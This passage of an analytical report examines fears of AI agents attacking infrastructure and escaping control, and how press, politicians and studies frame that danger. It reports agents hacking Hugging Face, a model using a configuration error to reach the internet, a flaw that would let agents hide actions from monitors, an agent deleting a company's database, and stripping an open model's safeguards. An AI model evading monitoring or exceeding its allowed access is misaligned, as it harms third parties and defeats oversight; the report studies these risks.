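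People can't watch every agent themselves. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Software checked every action before it took place and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A second system examined the agents' work afterwards and marked about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review. About 50 of these reached a person. If an agent could deceive or avoid this software, people might not learn that they needed to switch the agent off.

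The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a review in which METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents at OpenAI could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop training. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October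 with internet access blocked.

These pauses count against the strongest version of step 6, that nobody could stop an AI system once it started to misbehave. They are weaker evidence about a system trying to avoid being stopped, since nothing suggests that these models resisted. The second pause is also a reason for concern, because a model reached the internet even though OpenAI had tightened its security after the first pause.

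Pausing training also doesn't switch a model off. It stops the training program from changing the parameters, but the company can still run the finished file. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done either. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

A company may also choose not to stop even if it can. Anthropic says that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was ahead. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, so verification would be difficult.

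### If copies run elsewhere

A developer's off switch works only on computers the developer controls. Many models are already beyond its reach without having escaped, because people published their parameters. Once others have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't switch off their copies or, as the AI Security Institute points out, repair weaknesses in them.

Copies that spread by breaking into computers would be harder to deal with, because nobody would have a list of them. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and they cite a security company's estimate that organisations typically take 10 days to detect an intrusion. Defenders would have to find and stop every copy, since a single remaining copy could start spreading again.

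But every copy would still run on somebody's computer. Qwen3.6-27B needs a processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, and a copy that used one without paying would have to hide its electricity use and network traffic from the processor's owner. The most capable closed models may need far more equipment, which would make them harder to hide, although smaller models are improving quickly.

For a water company, cutting the connection to the pump's controller would be more urgent than finding the copies. Staff can do this and work the pump by hand without knowing where the copies are, but they may have to keep the controller disconnected until they have repaired the flaw that let a copy in.

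## Earlier fears about computers and infrastructure

Long before AI models could write programs, people feared that whoever controlled computers would also control the machines those computers ran. Since 1970, the supposed threat has changed from a military computer to a teenage hacker, then to terrorists and foreign states, and now to AI systems, but the belief has changed much less. Most people who voiced it treated breaking into a computer as the same thing as taking control of the machines it ran.

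### A military computer and a boy with a modem

In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US government puts a computer called Colossus in charge of its nuclear missiles. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine and demands a link to it. When the two countries cut the link, the computers launch missiles to force the governments to restore it. Nobody can switch Colossus off, because its designers sealed it inside a mountain to protect it from attack.

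Colossus's owners connect it to the missile system themselves, so it never has to break in. The film is therefore about delegated control and step 6, the claim that people could not stop the machine. It is not known to have influenced any policy.

*WarGames* (1983) added a hacker, a teenager who dials telephone numbers at random in search of new computer games, reaches a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The air force has recently put this computer in charge of launching missiles, because too many officers refused to turn their keys in a drill. The boy can't control the computer, and the danger comes from the computer itself, which keeps playing after everyone wants it to stop and tries to work out the launch codes.

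President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on the weekend of its release, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. On 8 June 1983, MEL Magazine reports, he described the plot to a White House meeting of cabinet members and congressmen. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) recounts that Reagan then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Government memos and studies followed, and Reagan signed a directive on computer security 15 months after asking his question.

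This is unusually good evidence that a film affected policy, though nearly every account of it relies on Kaplan's research. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), doesn't mention the film in its published paragraphs. It also continued programmes from an earlier directive, so the government was already working on part of the problem. The screenwriters had wondered whether an outsider could telephone a military computer, and FindLaw reports that this was possible because officers wanted to work from home at weekends. Their adviser, the computer scientist Willis Ware, had been warning about such weaknesses since 1967, so Reagan seems to have learned from a film what specialists had been telling the government for years.

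The directive that resulted from Reagan's question also deals with a narrower danger than the film, in which a computer almost starts a war. It orders government bodies to protect classified and other sensitive information from foreign states, terrorists and criminals who might intercept it or get into the computers that hold it. The published text does not address intruders taking control of weapons or machinery.

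Members of Congress also saw clips of *WarGames* at hearings on computer security, according to BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller*. In 1986 Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main US law against hacking.

### Warnings of an "electronic Pearl Harbor"

In 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau told Congress that poorly protected computers were an "electronic Pearl Harbor" waiting to happen. He was comparing a future computer attack to Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet in 1941. Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, studied how Americans used this comparison from 1991 to 2016. C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), an article about the study, reports that the phrase kept much the same meaning throughout: a cyberattack on infrastructure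 with catastrophic physical effects. Academic and industry experts criticised the comparison, but officials kept using it and the news media repeated it uncritically.

However, the expected attacker kept changing. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) describes how American warnings moved from foreign spies in the 1980s to terrorists in the 1990s, then to hostile states early in George W. Bush's presidency, back to terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and to Iraq and other states before the war of 2003. Different countries and groups can be dangerous at different times, but Lawson also cites critics who found that those giving the warnings had offered very little evidence for them.

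In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler quoted an unnamed former intelligence official as saying, "Give me $1 million and 20 people and I will shut down America." In a 2010 book, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake imagined a cyberattack that destroys or seriously disrupts all US infrastructure in 15 minutes and kills thousands of people.

The best-known warning came from Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, in a speech to business executives in New York in October 2012. He said that attackers could "gain control of critical switches", derail trains carrying dangerous chemicals, contaminate city water supplies and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He called this a possible "cyber Pearl Harbor". His main recent example was an attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco that had made more than 30,000 computers useless. The damage was serious, but it was to office computers,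 so it did not show that the attackers could control critical switches.

Panetta wanted Congress to pass a law on infrastructure security. The Senate blocked the bill a month later, and in February 2013 President Obama issued a weaker executive order that relied on voluntary standards. The attack Panetta described has not happened, though the intruders who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 controlled switches, but only for hours.

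### The year 2000 problem

People also feared that infrastructure would fail on 1 January 2000 without any attacker. To save memory, programmers had often stored years as two digits, so that 1998 became 98. Suppose a program works out how long ago a pump had its last service by subtracting one year from another. For a pump serviced in 1998, the program gets the right answer in 1999 and a senseless one in 2000:

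- In 1999: 99 − 98 = 1 year
- In 2000: 0 − 98 = −98 years

A program with this fault might print a nonsensical number, cancel the next service or stop working. Nobody knew how many such programs there were, and many industrial devices contained chips whose code their owners had never seen. Officials, consultants and journalists warned that power stations, water plants and telephone networks might fail at the same time. These warnings reached almost everybody, and some families stored food and bought generators. The consultancy Gartner estimated that repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide.

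The power stayed on when the year 2000 began. Some radiation monitoring equipment failed at a Japanese nuclear power station, but this did not endanger the reactor. A less visible fault did more harm in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong results in tests for Down's syndrome. Staff did not find the fault until May.

One explanation for the lack of disasters is that the repairs worked. Programmers had found and corrected many real faults, often by setting a system's clock forward to see what happened. Successful repairs would make the original danger look imaginary. A special committee of the US Senate took this view in its final report, *Crisis Averted*.

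Others think the danger was overstated. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent much less than the United States or Britain, yet they had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries relied less on old, custom software and could use fixes that manufacturers had already made for customers elsewhere. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why many small businesses in the United States also did little and had few problems.

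Each explanation is probably right for some systems. Banks and pension funds calculate with dates constantly, and without repairs many of their programs would have given wrong answers. The danger to machinery seems to have been smaller. By early 1999 the body that oversees the reliability of North America's electricity grid had reported that most of the faults its members found were errors such as wrong dates in logs, which would not have interrupted the supply. The controller of the water pump described earlier compares the depth of the water with two limits and doesn't use the date. So step 2, that physical systems run on code, can be true even if some flaws in the code don't affect the equipment.

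### Whether society collapses when the power goes off

Sean Lawson, a communication researcher, uses the term "cyber-doom" for stories in which a cyberattack destroys infrastructure and causes the economy or society to collapse. In 2011 he assumed for the sake of argument that an attack could disable infrastructure on a large scale, and asked whether the collapse would follow. Since no such attack had taken place, he used historical and sociological studies of wartime bombing, blackouts, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina.

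The closest parallel is the fear of bombing. In the 1920s, military theorists in Britain and the United States argued that a modern country depended on so many connected systems that a sudden attack from the air would cause panic and paralysis. When New York had several blackouts in the 1930s and people stayed calm, the theorists answered that a deliberate attack would be different. In the Second World War, bombing killed huge numbers of people, but the survivors rarely panicked, and Britain, Germany and Italy all increased the amount of electricity they generated. Even in Hiroshima, people restored power to some areas within a day of the atomic bomb.

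Lawson found the same pattern in peacetime. In August 2003 a blackout affected 50 million people in the United States and Canada for up to two days and cost an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. In New York, residents directed traffic at junctions where the lights had failed, and a sociologist who observed them saw no panic or increase in crime. After Hurricane Katrina some people looted, but many more helped each other.

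Lawson concludes that doom scenarios overstate technology's role in keeping a society together and understate the role of people. He also thinks such stories do harm because they encourage governments to treat crime and spying as war. *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly argues that these scenarios underestimate how well economies withstand damage and how quickly people repair it.

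These cases are good evidence against social collapse, but they don't show that a long failure would be harmless, because people can behave sensibly in a disaster and still die from heat, cold or a lack of medical care. Lawson wrote that the 2003 blackout caused few or no deaths, though he noted one report of 11 deaths. The following year, the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that it had caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. Katrina killed more than a thousand people.

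A cyberattack might also differ from the disasters that Lawson studied. *Past is Prologue*, a MITRE publication by Bristow and Lachow that is not presented as a reply to Lawson, argues that attackers can disrupt several kinds of infrastructure across the country and single out key equipment. A hurricane damages whatever is in its path, whereas an attacker could wait until engineers had repaired a substation and then attack it again. This objection applies less to the bombing cases, because bombers also chose their targets and came back. But wartime governments had years to organise repairs and civil defence, and a modern city depends on computers for far more than a city did in 1940.

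Few critics have answered Lawson directly. *cyber doom stories* (2021), a blog post, questions his claim that the rhetoric succeeds because it frightens people. The post favors this explanation but doubts that there is much quantitative evidence for it, since the three papers Lawson cites are essays. It also suggests that most people probably don't care about infrastructure most of the time, which fits the surveys described earlier, in which hardly anyone mentioned power or water without a prompt. Reid, in a doctoral dissertation that also compares early air power with cyber conflict, puts more weight on how governments think. In this account, officials are afraid because they find it hard to tell whether another country's activity on a network is defensive or the start of an attack.

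### When AI became the villain

Fear of AI was already common in films when few Americans ranked it among their greatest technological worries. *Terrifying Technologies* (Schneier, 2015), a post on Schneier's security blog, reproduces a list of Americans' top technology fears, with cyberterrorism first and artificial intelligence seventh, behind robots. The list appears to come from Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears. In Chapman's 2026 data, two fears about AI ranked above cyberterrorism. The items differ too much for an exact comparison, but AI has clearly moved up.

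The US Department of Homeland Security analyzed public narratives about AI and their implications for the security of infrastructure. That focus makes the analysis sometimes relevant to current debates, but it dates from July 2017, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Week 9 Readings and Videos*, a page of university course material. That was years before the public could watch an AI model write a working program.

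According to OODA Loop's *DHS Issues Report on AI Risk to Critical Infrastructure*, the Department of Homeland Security found that most of the conversation was about AI's benefits. Talk of unemployment was increasing, while talk of safety hazards was declining. The department named four risks for officials to prepare for: mass job losses, threats to privacy, ignorance of the technology's limits, and failures of safety and ethics. The list does not specifically include an AI system breaking into a power station, though that could fall under safety.

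OODA Loop's summary doesn't explain whose conversations the department analysed, how many there were or how it sorted them. The findings are therefore weak evidence about public opinion even in 2017 and can't show what people believe now. At most, they suggest that the present fear was not yet prominent at the time of the analysis.

### What earlier warnings can teach

The record gives good reason to doubt that society soon falls apart when the machinery stops. It says less about how likely a major attack is. In the 35 years since Schwartau's warning, no cyberattack has come close to the predicted catastrophe. But suppose that the chance of one had been 8% in every year, independently of the others. The probability of 35 years without a catastrophe would then be

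0.92^35 ≈ 0.05

or about 1 in 20. A clean record of this length makes a much higher yearly risk unlikely, but it can't show that the risk is negligible. It also says little about the future if AI is changing the risk.

Some past attackers did not do more damage because they lacked the expertise, part of which AI models can now supply. Others may have had the ability but not the motive. CSIS expects Iran, for example, to cause major damage in the United States with cyberattacks only if it has already decided on a major armed conflict. An AI agent that oversteps while trying to finish a job may have no comparable reason to hold back.

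The old warnings are least useful for step 5. Computers that acted against their owners' wishes appeared only in the films. In the real episodes, either people chose the targets or a program followed its code when it reached a date its author had not planned for. None of the software could look for another route when the first one failed. If the warnings were exaggerated, that is not evidence that today's agents will stay within their limits. The incidents of July 2026 are a better guide to whether they will.

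The year 2000 repairs are encouraging because they show that owners all over the world can find and correct faults before a disaster if they take the danger seriously. But those owners had a fixed deadline and knew what kind of mistake to look for. They could also test a system by setting its clock forward, and no test that simple exists for an AI agent.

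## How the press, experts and politicians present the danger

People who speak publicly about the danger of AI seldom set out all six steps. They usually blame somebody or something, and their choice affects which steps they mention. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects its cause, its culprit and its remedy. Five frames have been common since 2023:

| Frame | Culprit | Usual remedy |
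|---|---|---|
| A machine that escapes | The AI system | Slow development down, or guarantee an off switch |
| A person who misuses it | Criminals, terrorists or spies | Limit access to capable models and protect likely targets |
| A careless company | AI developers | Regulation and legal liability |
| A rival country | A foreign government | Stay ahead of the rival |
| An exaggeration | People who gain from alarm | Discount the warnings |

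One text can use several of these. No known study has counted how often each appears in English-language news, but in the Russian count of news articles described earlier, AI-assisted crime had become a far more common topic than a machine uprising by 2026.

### A machine that escapes

On 8 October 2023 the American television programme "60 Minutes" broadcast an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible. The interviewer, Scott Pelley, asked what would happen if AI systems wrote and ran their own code. According to the transcript in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), Hinton called this a serious worry and said that one way such systems "might escape control is by writing their own computer code to modify themselves".

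Hinton went almost directly from step 1, that AI can write code, to step 6, that people could not stop it. He skipped steps 2 to 4 and didn't mention breaking into computers or running equipment. When Pelley suggested turning the systems off, Hinton answered that the systems would be able to manipulate people, having learned how from novels and Machiavelli. In that scenario the off switch still works, but the AI system talks people out of using it. Hinton was more cautious about step 5. He said that a takeover was possible but that he was not predicting one, and he doubted that people could be sure of preventing AI systems from ever wanting to take over.

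Some retellings linked code and escape more closely than the interview did. CBS News's written summary replaces Pelley's question with the sentence "AI systems are already writing computer code" and then quotes Hinton on escape. A reader could easily conclude that AI systems had begun to escape, although in 2023 such systems mostly wrote code for programmers to use. Fortune (2023) retold Hinton's remark as systems modifying themselves and "in a sense going rogue", a phrase that does not appear in the CBS transcript.

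The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about language models, published the transcript of Geoffrey Hinton's *60 Minutes* interview with his objections inserted. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, he concluded that Hinton was wrong about some of the science but right about what was at stake. Critics who think an expert overstates what AI systems understand can therefore still share the expert's concern.

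The physicist Max Tegmark had linked code with control six months before Hinton did. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (TIME, 25 April 2023), he listed things that developers should not do with powerful AI and said that the industry had already done all of them. The list begins with "Don't teach it to code" and "Don't connect it to the internet". Tegmark objects to teaching AI to code because that helps it to improve itself, and to connecting it because it could learn to manipulate people or gain power. Neither reason is that AI could hack systems such as the power grid.

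In Tegmark's account, AI that can write code improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. He expects a superintelligent system with almost any open-ended goal to protect itself and gather resources, and to harm people as a side effect. This is an argument for step 5, but he mentions cyberattacks only in a list of lesser dangers and doesn't explain how the system would come to operate any particular machine. The engineering barriers described earlier might not stop a sufficiently intelligent system, but his essay gives no reason to think that a less intelligent one could run a water plant.

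By September 2026, the heads of AI companies were also describing the danger this way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could escape human control entirely and said development had to slow, according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*. Members of both US parties supported a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, and one of them, Ted Lieu, said humans must be able to turn off all AI models and agents. The bill's name draws attention to turning AI off, but OpenAI's difficulty in July had been recognising that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own.

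### A person who misuses it

The essay *Will cybersecurity capabilities cause the first mass casualties from AI?* comes much closer to the six-step argument than Hinton or Tegmark does. Its author posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website, during Joe Biden's presidency, and intended it as something people could send to a cousin or friend who followed politics but not AI. It was not influential, and its only comment is an automatic summary. But it is one of the few texts that describe the feared scenario from beginning to end in ordinary language.

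In the story, a European ecoterrorist group decides in 2026 to shut down the Texas power grid. It downloads an open-weight model and uses an online guide to remove its safeguards for less than $200. The model plants malicious software on a reference website that grid engineers use. When they visit the site, the software gets into the grid's control systems, increases the flow of electricity and destroys the transformers. Engineers in other countries use the same website, so transformers fail around the world. The factories that could replace them have no electricity, and famine follows.

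People choose the target in this story, so step 5 is unnecessary. The story concentrates on step 3 and on the part of step 6 about undoing the damage, and it covers step 4 in one sentence. The author supports step 3 by calling programming "a skill extremely similar to hacking", which is roughly what the public infers. The story has no protective relays to disconnect the equipment and no operators who notice anything. By contrast, the attackers in Ukraine in 2015 needed months of preparation to cause a blackout of a few hours.

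The author admits that the models of the time could do much less than the one in the story, and notes that utilities run a patchwork of software, which makes it less likely that an attacker could disable all of them at once. This is a good objection to the story's worldwide blackout. Some of the history is wrong, though the author had asked readers to check the facts. The author writes that Russia cut off Ukraine's power during Independence Day celebrations and that recovery took three days. Independence Day is in August, and the blackouts of 2015 and 2016 both happened in December and lasted hours.

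In the essay's last scenario, a superintelligent model causes meltdowns at nuclear power stations, including those with no internet connection. The model decides to do this through calculations that people can't understand, and the essay doesn't explain how it gets past the physical separation. Engineers can't check an unspecified method the way they can check whether malicious software could get from a website to a breaker. The story about terrorists, though wrong in places, is therefore more useful for finding out whether the fear is justified.

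Security agencies also prefer to present the danger this way, for example in the August advisory on Siemens controllers. This fits the known attacks on industrial equipment, because people chose the targets in all of them. It doesn't cover an AI agent that breaks into another organisation's computers while trying to finish a test.

### A careless company

Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes a September 2026 statement by Evan Greer, director of the American digital rights group Fight for the Future. Greer said that nobody could trust the AI industry to regulate itself, and demanded strict regulation that would hold companies accountable for harm they had already done and prevent more. The statement covers both people using AI to kill each other and "AI agent swarms" doing immense harm.

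Because Greer names both dangers, the argument holds whether or not step 5 is true. It also leaves out steps 1 to 4. A company that releases a dangerous product may be responsible for the result whether a criminal gave the orders or an agent overstepped. The Hugging Face attack supports this view, because OpenAI had failed to act on several warnings. But this framing can make developers look like the only careless companies. A water company that lets an AI system run its pumps without a separate cut-off could be careless even if the developer had done everything properly.

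Truthout reported that AI companies had asked to regulate themselves instead of having government oversight. CBN reported almost the opposite, that industry leaders quickly agreed government-backed limits were needed. President Trump apparently understood them that way too, since in Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’* he asks why AI companies want regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy.

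### A rival country

On 13 September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article warning that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order. Gulf News reports that he called AI the main battleground of global technological competition and singled out Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking abilities. A day later, according to CBN, Trump told a Los Angeles conference by telephone that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China.

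Chen and Trump each describe the other's country as the danger. Chen's warning depends on steps 1 and 3, because a foreign government could attack China with a model that is good at hacking. It doesn't require step 5, because a government would give the orders. Trump uses the threat from China mainly to argue against delay. If losing to China is the worst outcome, a pause looks more dangerous than anything a company's own agents might do.

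This remedy conflicts with the one in the escape frame. Tegmark advises against starting an arms race because a race rewards speed over safety. He also wrote that no participant can pause alone, and people worried about a rival country would accept that as a reason not to pause. In these remarks, neither Chen nor Trump discusses how an attacker would go from accessing a computer to controlling a physical machine, although both countries could protect their own equipment without slowing AI development or winning a race.

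### An exaggeration

Trump put this view most bluntly on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. In a series of posts he called himself a "Hoax Buster" and said the fear that AI would take over and destroy the world, with "Robots" that "will be marching into our Cities", was another hoax. He compared it to the investigation into his links with Russia and to global warming. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that he also accused the Democrats of promoting the fear. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, later said the president meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, had in fact warned that everyone might die in the immediate future.

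Trump rejects steps 5 and 6 and doesn't discuss the others. His posts give no reason to think that an AI system couldn't break into a utility or that the utility's staff could stop it. He ridicules the idea of an army of robots, which is not part of the six-step argument. Basu (2026) writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that the president has made the debate starkly personal, and his attacks on Amodei support this description. Trump was less dismissive when he spoke to the conference by telephone that day, calling the whole thing a hoax but also saying that "we have to be a little bit careful".

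Another version blames people who sell AI or campaign about it. The investor Brad Gerstner complained to CBN of "hyperbolic scare tactics" that he thought concealed a political agenda. Other critics suspect a commercial motive, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Trump's question about bankruptcy is a problem for that theory, since companies rarely promote a product by asking for rules that are expensive to follow. Defenders of the theory can reply that rules often cost small competitors more than large ones. But AISI's tests of Mythos Preview suggest that a warning can be true even when it benefits the person who gives it.

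The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case against the fear. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) blames companies, researchers and journalists for exaggerating what AI can do. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. It argues that people decide how much power to give a system and can limit it with methods engineers already use on other machines, such as minimal permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They also expect AI to spread slowly in work where mistakes are dangerous.

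Narayanan and Kapoor's argument deals with steps 4 and 6, which most of the other texts leave out. It fits a well-run plant, but it is less convincing about owners who could apply such limits but don't, such as PocketOS or the utilities that still use factory passwords.

A related criticism is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, replies to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. Tegmark had also responded to this criticism. He supported more work on present harms but compared the criticism to refusing to discuss an approaching asteroid because doing so would distract from climate change. His comparison assumes that the danger from AI is real, which many of his critics doubt.

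### "Hacked", "escaped" and "rogue"

The July attack on Hugging Face was a real event for journalists to describe. Investigators later published detailed accounts of it, so the press reports can be compared with those accounts word by word.

"Hacked" is accurate, since the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and copied private data. But the word can mean either access or control, and a reader already worried about power stations may take it to mean control, although nobody has reported that the agents operated any equipment. Salon's *Hoax* (2026) refers to "swarms of AI bots" that "autonomously undertook massive hacking operations". "Swarms" is fair for about 700 agents that exchanged messages. "Autonomously" is right in that no person told them to attack Hugging Face, but people had given them a hacking task.

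"Escaped" is partly accurate. Gulf News wrote that the models had "broken out of their secure testing spaces", while Outlook India, citing the news agency AFP, used "escaped". The agents did get around limits on their internet access, but they kept running on OpenAI's computers while they sent commands to other people's. No known report says that they copied a model's parameters to a computer outside the company. Where the agents ran matters for step 6, because OpenAI could have stopped them at any time if it had known what they were doing. "Escaped" also makes the barrier sound stronger than it was, since the agents soon found a new route to the internet after OpenAI had blocked the known ones.

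"Rogue" is the least accurate of the three, because it suggests an agent that has turned against its owner. Fortune headlined its August article on the investigations "OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face", but the investigation by Wijk and colleagues points mainly to overstepping to get a good mark. The same word appears in Computing's headline about the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Readers can't tell from the word that one was a coordinated break-in and the other an accident. It even appears in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), which summarises the president as saying that he is a sufficient guardrail against "rogue artificial intelligence".

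OpenAI titled its own account *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and Anthropic also wrote of "incidents", a term that covers anything from a misplaced file to a break-in. Such a broad term can play down what the agents did to another company, although the word "rogue" in a headline can exaggerate their independence.

### Whether human-like wording changes opinions

Critics of words like "rogue" often assume that describing AI as if it were a person makes readers fear it more or expect too much of it. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They paid Americans on the website Prolific to answer questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Excluding people who failed a reading test left 815 participants.

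Participants were assigned articles at random. Most read neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Half of these readers got a version that described the systems in human terms, and half got the same content in plainer wording. For example, the first version stated that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", where the second had "the mechanisms behind them".

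One group of questions was about losing control of AI. After reading, participants had to agree or disagree with statements such as that humans might no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. Agreement fell in every group, but this doesn't mean that the articles reassured people. The researchers had used different and milder statements beforehand, for example that AI can influence people's opinions. The useful comparison is therefore between the groups. These are the changes in average agreement on a five-point scale:

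| Articles about | Human-like wording | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | −0.29 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems | −0.75 | −0.69 |

The average effect of human-like wording is the mean of the first column minus the mean of the second:

(−0.29 − 0.75) / 2 − (−0.41 − 0.69) / 2 = 0.03

Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording made almost no difference overall. Their Bayes factor of 7.14 in favour of no effect means the data are about seven times as likely if the wording makes no difference as they are if it has the kind of effect the researchers considered meaningful. For language models alone, agreement was 0.12 higher with human-like wording, and the factor was only 1.94, which the researchers treat as inconclusive. The wording could therefore still have a small effect on fears about chatbots.

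The experiment can't show whether "rogue" frightens people, because it tested a much milder word, "think", in calm explanatory articles. Participants also read the articles only once, while people who follow the news may see such language every day.

Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI. One article described how an AI system might seek power by hacking systems and controlling infrastructure, which is close to the fear this report covers. Afterwards, these readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale. Their confidence that testing can make AI safe also fell by 0.32 points, although the researchers had again changed the questions.

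The result on losing control was inconclusive. These readers' agreement fell by 0.14 points, less than in any other group, so the articles may have made them more worried than they would otherwise have been. But Hou and colleagues compared this group's answers only with its own earlier ones. There is good evidence that an article's content can change opinions, but it is stronger for opinions of AI in general than for the fear that people will lose control of it.

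### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the criticism by *Nature*'s editors that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harm than about existential risk, and reading about catastrophe did not reduce their concern about immediate harm.

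In a summary from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. Her caution is appropriate, because the experiments are strong evidence about what individual readers worry about after seeing a few headlines, but they don't measure how editors divide space on a front page or how legislators divide their time. It is harder for a parliament to pass laws on two problems than for a reader to worry about both.

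### Which warnings people prefer

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about harms close to people's lives. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

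Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth of the six themes. This method forces people to choose between messages, so they can't call everything important. But it only ranks the messages against each other and doesn't show how many people any of them would persuade. The study also didn't measure whether anyone signed a petition.

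Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond more to dangers they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. They want people to campaign for regulation, so they have an interest in finding a message that works. However, their result counts against the message many other campaigners prefer.

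None of the six themes was about infrastructure. The researchers' reasoning suggests that a warning about a power cut might work better than one about extinction, because nearly everyone has experienced a power cut. It might also work worse than a warning about jobs, since most power cuts end within hours. There is no known test of such a message.

### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He made his case for about 13 minutes, discussed it for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event.

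About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. On average, they put the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% beforehand and 56.9% afterwards, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average increase of 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This pattern is plausible because newcomers have more to learn from a talk, but the groups are very small.

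The study is weak evidence that the arguments themselves changed minds. It had no comparison group that heard a different talk, people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree, and Soares helped write the study. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and the result would be too high if those who disagreed were more likely to leave early. The audience was also unusual. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question, the median answer was 5%.

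Even if the talk caused the whole change, it affected people's views about extinction, not machinery. A listener could accept Soares's conclusion because of Tegmark's argument about superintelligence and still have no opinion on whether an intruder in a water company's office could reach a pump.

Hou and colleagues, like Kestin and Soares, surveyed people within minutes of the reading or the talk, and neither study followed them up. Outside such studies, people read opposing frames on the same day, and the effects may cancel out. Between March and September 2026, news organisations covered the Hugging Face attack, the companies' warnings and the president's dismissal of them, yet general opinion of AI in Quinnipiac's polls hardly changed.
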